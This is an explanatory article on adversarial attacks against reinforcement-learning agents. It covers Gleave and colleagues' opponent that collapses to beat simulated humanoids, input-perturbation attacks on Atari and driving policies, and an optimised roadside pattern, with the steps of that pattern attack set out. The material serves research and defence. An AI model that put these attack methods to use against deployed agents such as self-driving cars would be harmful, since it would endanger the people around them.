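# Attacks on AI agents through another agent's permitted actions, and how realistic they are for deployed systems

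## Agents, opponents and two ways to attack what an agent observes

An adversarial policy is a way of behaving that an attacker develops to make a particular AI agent fail. The attacker takes part in the same environment as the agent, as a rival player, driver or trader would, and never touches the agent's code, its sensors or the data that pass between them. The agent's observations are therefore accurate, but it fails because the attacker's actions create a situation that it handles badly.

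*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), a preprint later published at the 2020 ICLR machine-learning conference, described this kind of attack and demonstrated it on simulated humanoid robots. Some of the robots lost to opponents that just collapsed on the ground. Most earlier work had studied attackers who alter the agent's input data directly. Gleave and colleagues considered this unrealistic for many applications, because other people can usually change what an agent observes only by acting in its surroundings.

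### How an agent learns to act

A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple example of an agent. Its environment is the flat around it, including the furniture and dirt. The state is a complete description of that environment at one moment, including the dust under the sofa. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, here a camera image and a bump sensor reading. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, makes the same distinction and warns that formulas in the field often write "state" where the agent has only an observation.

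The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions such as driving forward or turning left. In current systems it is often a neural network, and it may give probabilities for several actions instead of always choosing the same one. The reward is a number the training procedure uses to measure how well the cleaner is doing, perhaps one point for each patch of floor cleaned and minus five for hitting a table leg. In reinforcement learning, the cleaner tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. The cleaner can therefore learn to cross a clean hallway, which earns nothing, to reach a dirty kitchen.

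What the cleaner does when a chair blocks the doorway depends on what it encountered in training, not on a written rule. A policy that performs very well on average in ordinary flats can still do something foolish when the furniture is arranged in a way it never encountered. In both kinds of attack, the attacker looks for situations that the policy handles badly.

### Self-play, and why it promised robust agents

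An agent learning to play Go or wrestle needs an opponent to practise against. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which the agent plays against copies or past versions of itself. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) used this method to train the simulated wrestlers, runners and penalty-takers that Gleave and colleagues later attacked. They pointed out that an equally skilled opponent is always about the right difficulty, so the practice gets harder as the agent improves. When each agent trained only against its opponent's most recent version, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was steadier and, in their judgement, produced "more robust policies".

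There is also a theoretical reason to expect robustness in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. An agent's exploitability is how much worse it does against its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would guarantee.

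Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example if a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who picks each sign at random with equal probability averages zero against any opponent. No strategy guarantees a higher average, so this one has an exploitability of zero. A player who always picks rock loses every game to an opponent who always picks paper, so that strategy has an exploitability of 1.

If self-play led to an equilibrium, the resulting agent would therefore have no weakness for an attacker to exploit. This is why Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the work, treats self-play agents as the interesting target. There is also a more practical reason to expect these agents to be hard to exploit. An agent that has played millions of games against an equally good opponent has probably met the easy tricks already, and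 training will tend to have removed the weaknesses they exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* about KataGo, the Go program they attacked.

Training an agent only against its previous version may not make it any less exploitable. Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors agent always plays rock. The next version learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the next returns to rock. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, which looks like progress, but they all have an exploitability of 1. Training against a random draw from all earlier versions helps, because the agent then has to do well against the average of its past strategies.

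According to the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably reaches a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, where players move in turn and both know the whole position. In other games, it can cycle through strategies and leave policies that are easy to exploit. The proof doesn't cover the simulated wrestlers, because they act at the same moment and each receives only part of the state. It does cover Go, but only for an idealised procedure. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and Wang and colleagues assume that no trained program plays optimally and that KataGo must have weak spots.

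### Editing the input, or acting in the world

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The two threat models that matter here differ in where the attacker intervenes.

In an input perturbation, the attacker changes the data the victim receives but not the world itself. Someone who has broken into the vacuum cleaner's camera feed could add a wall across an open doorway, and the cleaner would turn back. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied this attack to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They took policies for four Atari video games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), trained with three different methods, and let the attacker alter the screen image before it reached the policy. For each pixel, the attacker computed whether brightening or darkening it would do more to push the network away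 from its preferred action, then shifted the pixel by a tiny fixed amount in that direction.

Shifting each pixel by 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more in many cases. Ordinary 8-bit image files cannot record so small a difference. In another variant, the attacker could change a few pixels by a large amount. The most damaging change in Pong was a fake ball drawn below the real one. The policy moved the paddle toward the fake ball and lost the point.

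Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalize this attacker in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, the attacker replaces what the victim observes with a false state ν(s), chosen from a limited set of states close to s. The victim picks its action for ν(s), but the environment continues from s. In Pong, for example, the ball stays on its real path whatever the policy observes. The attack does damage only because the victim acts on a different state from the one the environment is in.

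An embodied opponent can influence the victim only by acting in the victim's environment. For example, a flatmate can make a robot vacuum cleaner turn back by putting a chair in the doorway, and its camera then shows a chair that is really there. Gleave and colleagues call such an image a natural observation, meaning one that accurately reflects a state that the participants' actions can bring about. Their attacker looks for natural observations that affect the victim as the doctored pixels affected the Atari policies.

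Recent papers still use both threat models. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), observation attacks assume an attacker who can access the agent's observation channel directly or infer what passes through it. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker intercepts sensor data before the policy acts on them. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes an attacker who can add its own agents to an open system but cannot manipulate the environment or anyone else's agents.

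### The game, and what happens when the victim stands still

Gleave and colleagues describe the encounter as a two-player Markov game, a standard model of two agents acting in one environment over many steps. It has four ingredients:

- a set of states, s;
- two sets of actions, one for the attacker (a) and one for the victim (v);
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a, v), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the players choose a and v in state s;
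- two reward functions, one for each player.

Each player tries to maximize its total reward over the game, usually with a discount that makes earlier rewards count for more. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

A game of this kind is hard to learn because both sides may be learning at once, so what the attacker discovers about the victim may stop being true. This difficulty disappears if the victim is frozen, meaning that its policy π does not change while the attacker learns.

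1. In state s the frozen victim chooses action v with a fixed probability π(v | s). The attacker may not know these probabilities, but they stay the same.
2. The victim's choice can therefore go into the transition rule as one more source of chance. From the attacker's side, the probability of reaching s′ after action a is Tₐ(s′ | s, a) = Σᵥ π(v | s) · T(s′ | s, a, v), the average over everything the victim might do. The attacker's reward absorbs the victim's choice in the same way.
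3. Only one decision-maker is left. States, the attacker's actions, a fixed transition rule and a fixed reward make up a Markov decision process, the ordinary single-agent problem that the vacuum cleaner also faces. The victim has become part of the furniture.

If the victim has a memory, its contents count as part of the state, and the argument goes through as before.

An attacker at rock-paper-scissors might face a frozen player who picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this player, rock averages 0, paper +0.25 and scissors −0.25. The attacker can try the three options until it notices that paper scores best, then play paper every time, without any theory of mixed strategies. An opponent who knew this could easily win with scissors, but no such opponent is in the game, so the attacker has no reason to learn anything except how to beat this one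 victim.

In a more complex game, the attacker cannot calculate the averages directly because it does not know π. It has to estimate them by playing, which is why Gleave and colleagues could use a standard reinforcement-learning method. The trained attacker's performance gives a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. A failed attack shows rather little, since a better attacker may exist.

The reduction also works when the attacker is an input editor rather than an embodied opponent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use it this way in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, where the attacker's "actions" are the false states it feeds to a frozen victim. The two threat models differ when the attacker is fixed and the victim learns. A victim facing a fixed embodied opponent has an ordinary single-agent problem, because its observations remain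 true. The problem is harder against a fixed input editor, because the victim has to work out the real state from falsified data, and a memory of past observations can help it do so.

Gleave and colleagues assume that the victim is frozen and that the game is zero-sum. They defend the first assumption by noting that developers commonly deploy models with fixed weights, and that for safety-critical systems they validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. This is plausible for a car's driving software between updates, but less so for a system that its operators retune every night. Gleave and colleagues consider only zero-sum games because in a cooperative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. For example, any pedestrian can stop a car that brakes for pedestrians, but the braking is not a defect. In a zero-sum game,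 a result worse than the one the best policy guarantees does point to a defect.

### What the attacker may do and what the attacker may know

In the Markov game, the attacker can take only permitted actions, meaning those the environment allows a participant to take. In board games, these are called legal moves. Wang and colleagues stress that their Go attackers have "no special powers" and place stones or pass like any player. An environment can also punish an action it permits. In the penalty shootout of Bansal and colleagues, a goalkeeper who strays too far from the goal is penalized and the game ends.

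A permitted action can still be illegal. This distinction doesn't arise in a simulated game, which has no law beyond its rules. On a street, any pedestrian can physically step out in front of a car against a red light, though in many places this is an offence. Whether it is illegal makes no difference to the car's policy, since the pedestrian appears in the camera image either way. The law affects how many people would try this and what happens to them afterwards.

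Attackers differ in how much they know about the victim. An attacker with white-box access can read the network's weights. Gray-box access, as Wang and colleagues define it, lets the attacker run the victim's network on any input and see the output, but not the weights. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a follow-up study of defences, keeps this definition. Anyone who can run a copy of the victim, as with open-source programs like KataGo, has at least gray-box access. Under black-box access, the attacker sees only the victim's actions. Gleave and colleagues allowed their attacker only this, but it could watch as many actions as it liked, and it trained for 20 million time steps against a victim that never stopped playing or sought help.

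An attacker who cannot practice on the real victim can develop the attack on a substitute and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a victim it was not developed on. Some papers use "black-box" for this situation. Huang and colleagues did so in 2017, when their attacker trained a separate Atari policy and used it to compute the pixel changes. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less about the victim, but it still did considerable damage in most games. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term in the same way. Two papers may therefore both report a black-box attack even though one attacker had millions of practice rounds against the victim itself and the other had none.

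## How acting in the world differs from editing the input

An invented braking rule shows how an input editor and an embodied opponent differ. Suppose a self-driving car computes a score from two features. One is d, the distance in metres to the vehicle ahead. The other is t, a number from 0 to 1 that describes the texture of a building beside the road. The car brakes when

3 − 10(d/50) + 4t > 0.

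Dividing d by 50 puts the two features on a similar scale. The distance term makes sense because a smaller gap raises the score. There is no good reason for texture to affect the score, but a network could learn something like this term if buildings of that kind stood near busy junctions in its training data.

With a gap of 20 metres and texture t = 0.1, the score is −0.6 and the car drives on. An attacker who can edit the input, changing each scaled feature by up to 0.05, lowers the distance feature from 0.40 to 0.35 and raises the texture from 0.10 to 0.15. The score rises to 0.1 and the car brakes. An opponent driving the vehicle ahead can also make the car brake by slowing down until the gap is 16 metres.

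| | True gap | Gap the car receives | Texture the car receives | Score | Does it brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20 m | 20 m | 0.10 | −0.6 | No |
| Input edit | 20 m | 17.5 m | 0.15 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Driver ahead slows | 16 m | 16 m | 0.10 | 0.2 | Yes |

Each attacker can give the car some inputs that the other cannot. The driver cannot change the building, and the editor cannot report a gap of 16 metres, because that would take a change of 0.08. Both could make the car receive a gap of 18 metres with the texture unchanged. The two attackers' options only partly overlap, so a car that withstands one may still fail against the other.

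Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found a similar gap in a real system, a classifier of handwritten digits. Its developers had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. The researchers changed the background pixels by any amount while leaving the digit legible, and the classifier failed every time. Drawing one line across the image at a random angle also made it fail, after a median of six tries and without access to the network.

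### How far each attacker can reach

For a simple weighted sum like the braking rule, an editor can add at most the size limit times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. Here that is 0.05 × (10 + 4) = 0.7, just over the 0.6 needed. Editing the distance alone would leave the score at −0.1, so the attack also needs the irrelevant texture feature. If the car used 100 other features with a weight of 0.1 each, editing them would add another 0.5. A camera image has many thousands of pixels, so changes too small to notice can add up to a different decision. The pixel attack on the Atari policies exploited the same effect, although neural networks are not simple sums.

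A small edit to the input can also make an agent act as if it were in a different situation. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated robot arm that plans with a world model, a learned model of how its surroundings change. The attacker, who has white-box access to the world model, alters the input image within a fixed limit so that the network encodes it much as it would encode a different state. The planner then starts from the wrong state.

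Researchers limit the size of an edit partly because the problem would be trivial if an editor could replace the whole observation and show the victim anything. Zhang and colleagues prove that when false states must be close to the true state, such as within a sensor's error, the attack reduces the victim's total expected reward by at most α × D. D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for a true state and for an allowed false one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. The factor α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R, where γ is the discount factor and R is the largest absolute reward possible in one step.

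This guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, α is about 19,800 × R, while the victim's total discounted reward can vary by only 200 × R. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the edits change the action probabilities by less than about 1%. Even so, it led Zhang and colleagues to a defence that penalizes policies in training for acting differently on neighbouring observations. This made the policies considerably more robust to edits.

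The same defence protects less against an embodied opponent, because the opponent can change the world to a state far from s. The car should also respond differently to a real gap of 16 metres than to one of 20 metres, so smoothing away that difference could make it drive worse.

An embodied opponent has other limits. In the sumo matches that Gleave and colleagues studied, each simulated robot receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The opponent directly controls only its own joint positions, which make up 24 of the numbers for humanoid robots and 15 for four-legged ones. The attack worked much better on the humanoids, as the researchers had expected, although the two bodies also differ in other ways. An input editor could falsify all the numbers, including the victim's readings of its own balance, which an embodied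 opponent could change only by pushing the victim. The rules also prevent a humanoid attacker from lying on the floor to confuse its opponent, because a humanoid that falls over loses immediately.

### How the effects build up over time

Editing the victim's input affects the world only through what the victim does next, while an opponent's action affects it directly. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes the edit as a change to the observation function, which determines what the agent receives in each state, and the opponent's action as a change to the transition function, which determines how the world changes.

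If the attacker stops editing the braking car's input, the car immediately receives the true distance to the vehicle ahead again. But it may already have braked in front of a lorry, and correct data will not undo that. A driver who parks across the lane, by contrast, keeps blocking it without doing anything more.

Editing can therefore take continuous work. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker reads the observation at every control step, uses its own models to search for a harmful change, and delivers the altered version to the victim. It needs no practice against the victim because it learns from recordings of safe behaviour, which may come from another controller. Gleave and colleagues' attacker needed a great deal of practice against the victim but no access to the victim's data.

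A long series of edits also gives the victim a chance to notice that something is wrong, but a victim without memory has only poor options. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the normally optimal policy earns nothing once an editor misreports the state, while a policy that acts at random, whatever it observes, still earns something.

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, show how memory can help an agent whose input is edited. In one example, the editor may swap the reports of states 1 and 2 but must report state 3 truthfully, and state 3 always leads to state 1. An agent that remembers it was just in state 3 therefore knows it is now in state 1, whatever the editor reports. They then add a fourth state that makes this inference less certain, and expect the editor to misreport that state more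 often.

Checking observations for consistency does not help against an embodied opponent, because its actions produce observations that follow from one another normally and agree across sensors. When the vehicle ahead slows down, it grows larger in the camera image and its radar distance falls. An attacker who can edit only the camera image would leave the radar distance unchanged. The opponent's behaviour may still look odd, but that is not evidence of false data.

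### When a changed decision is an error

After the edit in the braking example, the vehicle ahead is still 20 metres away, so if driving on was right before the edit, it is still right and braking is an error. This makes bounded edits easy to study, because the correct answer for the original input is also correct for the edited one. Gilmer and colleagues recount that early researchers intended small edits as a toy problem for this reason, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems. However, the best defences seemed not to work under other threat models.

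There are exceptions. The original decision may have been wrong, in which case an edit could correct it. A large edit might also insert a pedestrian so convincing that any driver who received the image would brake. Braking would be wrong for the actual road, but the fault would lie with the camera feed, not the policy.

A permitted action changes the agent's actual situation. If the action cuts the gap to 16 metres, braking may be what a careful driver would do, so the changed decision alone is not evidence of an error. The agent's decision should be compared with what a competent agent would do in the new state, given the same observations and opponent.

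Suppose a van stops in the lane, and a competent driver would wait two minutes for a chance to pass, but a self-driving car waits twenty. Only the extra eighteen minutes are due to a weakness in the car's policy. Similarly, an opponent in a game can beat the victim just by playing well, which shows only that the victim is the weaker player. Gleave and colleagues had to rule this out for their robots. They argue that a robust victim could easily have won, and they support this with a test in which victims that could not observe the attacker's position did better.

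The standard is harder to apply outside games, because someone has to decide what a competent agent would do. A chess program clearly should not lose to an opponent who moves at random, but drivers disagree about how long to wait behind a van, and a trading program may have good reasons to accept a loss.

### Is acting more realistic than editing?

Gleave and colleagues base their case for realism on how much of a system's input other people can change. Pedestrians and other drivers can change a self-driving car's camera image, but only in physically possible ways, so they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader on an exchange can place orders that appear in a rival program's market data, but cannot alter a third party's orders.

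Gilmer and colleagues reviewed work on defending image classifiers against small edits and asked whether a real attacker would bother with such edits. In the standard set-up, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. They could not find a convincing case in which an attacker needed an edited image that people could not tell from the original.

In the best-known example, researchers suggested that an attacker might subtly alter a stop sign to make self-driving cars misread it. This takes expertise and may not work on a deployed system. Knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers already have to make cars safe at junctions where the sign is missing.

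The attackers that Gilmer and colleagues consider realistic have much more freedom than small edits allow. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film it from a television screen, because viewers will tolerate obvious changes. A spammer can write an email from scratch as long as it still contains the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can put anything in front of its camera. An attacker can even keep submitting ordinary, unaltered examples until the classifier gets one wrong, which they call the test set attack. Some defences against small edits make this attack easier because they increase the error rate on ordinary images.

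Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument in the paper itself. He wrote that in security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. Small edits can produce such errors even when the edited inputs almost never occur naturally.

Gilmer and colleagues' argument challenges the assumption that edits are small more than the assumption that attackers can edit the input. A spammer or a person uploading a video supplies the whole input, so direct control over it is normal. A car or a wrestling robot collects its own observations, so an outsider would first need access to the channel that carries them. Gleave and colleagues' argument is therefore persuasive for agents with their own sensors, but much less persuasive for systems that accept files from strangers.

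An attacker who controls a car's camera feed may have little reason to keep the edits small. They could freeze the picture or replace it with an old recording, unless a person or a monitoring program would notice. Tests that allow only tiny edits may underestimate this attacker.

Sensor attacks also do not always require a break-in. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that use learned models to predict the effects of their actions, lists several attacks on satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In a spoofing attack, for example, the attacker sends false signals to the sensor from outside. Liu and colleagues report that realistic attackers can change where a vehicle seems to be, which space seems occupied and how things seem to be moving. The agent's predictions may then be consistent with each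 other but start from a false picture of the present. These attacks count as input edits because they produce false observations, but faking a position or obstacle gives the attacker much coarser control than choosing the value of every pixel.

Edits can also model ordinary sensor error, with no attacker involved. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. This is a good reason to study edits, but a worst-case attacker picks the most harmful error at every step, which a faulty sensor is unlikely to produce. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes random changes of limited size as a baseline, to test whether noise alone makes the agents unsafe.

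Research on both kinds of attack takes some of the attacker's access for granted. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explicitly sets aside how the attacker gained the ability to change observations. In its more restrictive scenario, the attacker can alter the data but not read them. According to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most work on embodied opponents assumes that attacker and victim share global observations, so the attacker knows where every agent is and how the victim's task is going, which is much more than a driver in traffic knows.

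The two kinds of attack also differ in effort and risk. Gleave and colleagues needed only about eight hours on four processor cores to train an attacker for one victim, but they did this in simulation, where nobody could be hurt. A driver who attacks this way has to be there, may be hurt and can be identified. An attacker who edits the input may be far away and able to attack many cars at once, but first has to get into their systems.

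### Placed objects and printed patterns

An attacker can also change the victim's surroundings in advance and then leave. In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a patterned panel beside a road could steer a car to a place the attacker chose. They used CarRacing, a simple driving game viewed from above.

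The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker recorded many drives, with random noise added to the car's actions, and trained a model to predict the next image from the current image and action.
2. The attacker chose a target image that showed where the car should end up, for example off the road.
3. Starting from a random pattern of 25 by 30 pixels, a program predicted the car's path over 25 time steps and measured how far it was from the target.
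4. The program adjusted the pattern to reduce that distance and repeated the process 1,000 times. For this it needed the car's complete policy, so the attacker had white-box access.

The pattern reduced the car's reward over those 25 steps by about 18% on a straight road and 32% on left and right turns. Random patterns reduced it by 11% on the right turn and had no effect in the other two scenarios. The car ended up roughly at the target position but did not face the target direction. On the straight road, the target was completely off the track, but the car ended up only partly off it. The attack was weaker when the panel was partly out of view.

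Buddareddygari and colleagues describe their attack as more practical than digital edits. The idea is more practical, since anyone can put up a sign, but the experiment doesn't establish this for real roads. The program still edited the input, pasting the pattern into the image the policy received and adjusting its position and shape as the car moved so that it looked like a fixed object. The experiment didn't include printing, changing light or a road-level camera, any of which could weaken the effect.

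A real panel beside the road would share features of both types of attack. Like an embodied opponent's action, it would physically exist, and the camera would record it correctly. But as with an input edit, the attacker would choose the pattern to exploit the network, and the pattern wouldn't change where the car should go. A car that left the road because of the panel would therefore have made an error, just as it would if the input had been edited. A concrete block in the lane is different because any competent driver would respond to it.

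It is less clear whether a car that misses a knocked-over stop sign has made an error. Gilmer and colleagues count this as a completely successful attack on the sign detector, which finds no upright sign. But a careful human driver who did not know the junction might also fail to stop. The car as a whole has made an error only if a competent driver would have noticed the danger another way, perhaps from the road layout or crossing traffic.

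Surveys classify these attacks differently. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, record whether the attacker uses an agent inside the environment, an agent outside it or no agent. Liu and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they affect the victim, from collecting training data to long-term use. They put adversarial policies under execution and control, along with small edits to a control policy's observations. They put patches, spoofed sensor signals and misleading text in the scene under state grounding, the stage at which an agent turns sensor data into an estimate of its surroundings.

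Liu and colleagues' classification helps identify the component under attack, but it groups true observations with false ones. For example, it places both a patterned sign and a spoofed lidar signal under state grounding. Comparing the lidar with a camera could reveal that the spoofed obstacle isn't there. The same comparison would confirm that the sign is real, but the car could still respond to it badly.

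## Simulated humanoid robots beaten by an opponent that falls over

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues established this kind of attack in an experiment on simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained two years earlier. The robots were simple, and researchers have since developed stronger attacks. The details still matter because Gleave's team tested several explanations for the robots' failures, and one test came close to isolating the cause.

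### The games and the training

The games run in MuJoCo, a program that simulates bodies, joints and the forces between them. Gleave and colleagues used four of them:

- **You Shall Not Pass.** Two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line on the far side, and the blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there.
- **Kick and Defend.** One humanoid takes a penalty kick against another. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, as long as it has stayed near the goal.
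- **Sumo Humans.** Two humanoids wrestle in a round arena, and the one still standing after the other has fallen wins.
- **Sumo Ants.** Two four-legged robots, which the researchers call ants, play the same game.

A humanoid has 17 motor-driven joints and an ant has 8. Each policy receives data on the joints of both robots and on the game, but no camera images. In sumo, the game data include each wrestler's distance from the edge of the ring and the time left. In the penalty game, they include the ball's position relative to the robot and the goalposts.

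Bansal and colleagues trained the victims for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. They released eleven policies that Gleave and colleagues could attack in these games: three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers, four ant wrestlers and one runner. That runner is the only victim in the best-known result, from You Shall Not Pass.

The attackers trained for 20 million steps, between 1.5% and 3% as many as the victims. Each started as a random network and played against a victim that was no longer learning. The attacker received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, with no added reward for falling over or confusing the victim.

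A reward this sparse usually makes learning very slow. Bansal and colleagues had given their robots extra rewards early in training, such as for standing up or moving forward, because a humanoid that moves at random almost never wins. In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said he had expected training without these extra rewards to fail, but that his co-author Michael Dennis had insisted on trying it.

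Having the attacker play goalkeeper probably helped the attack succeed. A goalkeeper wins by default if the kicker never kicks the ball, so the attacker only has to make the kicker malfunction. An attacker playing kicker would also have to score. Gleave told Filan that the team tried both roles early on and concentrated on the goalkeeper because it worked better. They did not go back to the kicker after improving their method.

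### A blocker that never stands up

The runner loses 47% of its games against a normal blocker trained by self-play and 86% against the adversarial blocker. The adversarial blocker drops to the ground at the start and stays there with its limbs contorted, and the runner falls over without the blocker touching it.

MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes a penalty game in which the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs while the striker dances sideways, stamps, waves an arm and falls over. Slides by Gleave and colleagues give this goalkeeper a 93% win rate, compared with 80% for a normal one. The improvement is smaller than in You Shall Not Pass because the normal goalkeeper already wins most games.

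The size of the effect varies between studies. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) reran the attack on the same games and compared it with newer attacks. Their version of the original attack won 56% of games in You Shall Not Pass, against 38% for a normal blocker. This improvement is clear but much smaller than the one Gleave and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because they trained five attackers for each victim and reported the best.

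Bui and colleagues also tested blockers that could not observe the runner. The normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, while the adversarial blocker's fell from 56% to 48%. A normal blocker has to react to where the runner goes, but the adversarial one seems to rely mostly on a routine that works wherever the runner is.

### The masking test

A robot lying on the ground might still win for an ordinary physical reason, for example because it is in the way. Gleave and colleagues tested this by hiding the attacker from the victim:

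1. They took the trained runner and left its network unchanged.
2. They replaced the numbers that describe the blocker's position with fixed values, typical of where a blocker stands at the start of a game. The runner still received accurate information about its own body.
3. They played this "masked" runner against the same adversarial blocker as before, without retraining either.
4. They also played it against the normal blocker, to measure how much the missing information would usually cost.

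The table gives the percentage of games that the runner won.

| | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal runner | 53% | 14% |
| Masked runner | 22% | 99% |

The masked runner won almost every game, even though the adversarial blocker was still physically present. If the blocker had been beating the normal runner by obstructing it, masking should have made the runner do no better, and probably worse. The normal runner's failure therefore depended on the numbers that described the blocker's position, and these numbers were accurate. The result also shows that the adversarial blocker was not just a better player, because a competent blocker should easily stop a runner that doesn't know where the blocker is.

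The test shows which part of the input caused the failure, but not which posture was responsible or what the network computed from that posture. Gleave and colleagues report a similar but less clear pattern in the other games.

Masking gives the runner a false position for the blocker, so it is also an edit to the runner's input. The false position helped against the opponent that falls over, but masking isn't a practical defence because the masked runner lost 78% of its games to a normal blocker. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore anything useless. The runner lacked this ability, so every input value an opponent could influence was a possible way to disrupt its play.

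### Unfamiliar behaviour was not enough

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner failed simply because it had never met an opponent that behaved so strangely. They tried two other strange opponents, one that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints and went limp. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. Gleave told Filan that the random opponent looked much like the adversarial one to a human viewer. The runner could therefore cope with a robot flailing on the ground, unless it flailed in a particular way.

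The evidence from the penalty game is weaker. Goalkeepers that moved randomly or stayed limp won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so some of the kickers' failures had little to do with a targeted attack.

The researchers also recorded each victim network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, while the victim played various opponents. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one normal opponent and measured how probable the activations from the other games were under that model. The adversarial opponents produced the least probable activations.

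Unusual activations accompany the attack, but they can't be the whole reason why the victim fails. Random opponents produced activations only slightly more probable than the adversary's, yet they hardly ever won outside the penalty game. (Gleave described the difference as larger when he spoke to Filan.) An alarm based on unusual activations might also go off for harmless opponents. In humanoid sumo, it might even go off for normal ones, because wrestlers from different training runs produced activations as improbable as those from random play.

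Gleave told Filan his guess was that the attack exaggerates cues that are useful in ordinary games. For example, if the way a goalkeeper faces usually predicts which way it will dive, a kicker could learn to step the other way. An attacker that twists its body into an extreme version of that cue could then make the kicker step so far that it loses its balance.

### Why self-play had not removed the weakness

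Bansal and colleagues had earlier tested a sumo wrestler's balance in simulated wind, with the inputs that describe its opponent set to zero. At the lowest force, the wrestler stayed upright for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a robot trained only to walk. The result made the victims look sturdy, but the test left out the information that the later attack would exploit.

The original rewards may also help to explain why the runner had not learned to deal with a collapsing blocker. In Bansal and colleagues' version of You Shall Not Pass, a blocker received:

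- 1,000 points if it stopped the runner and was standing at the end;
- 0 points if it stopped the runner but had fallen;
- −1,000 points if the runner got through.

Under these rules, a blocker that stopped the runner 86% of the time but always ended on the ground would average 0.86 × 0 − 0.14 × 1,000 = −140 points. One that stopped the runner 47% of the time and was always standing when it did would average 0.47 × 1,000 − 0.53 × 1,000 = −60. Collapsing would have scored worse than ordinary blocking, so self-play gave the blocker little incentive to specialize in it. The goalkeeper had a similar incentive, with 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing after a successful defence. Bansal and colleagues added these bonuses because they made the goalkeeping look more realistic.

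Gleave and colleagues changed the scoring so that any stop counted as a win for the blocker, which gave their attacker no reason to stay on its feet. The runner had already been trained to get past fallen blockers as well as standing ones, since in the original game it lost 1,000 points for being stopped by either. But the change suggests that the runner had trained mostly against opponents that were trying to stay upright. It had probably faced fallen blockers too, because early versions could barely stand, but not ones that had learned which postures would disrupt it.

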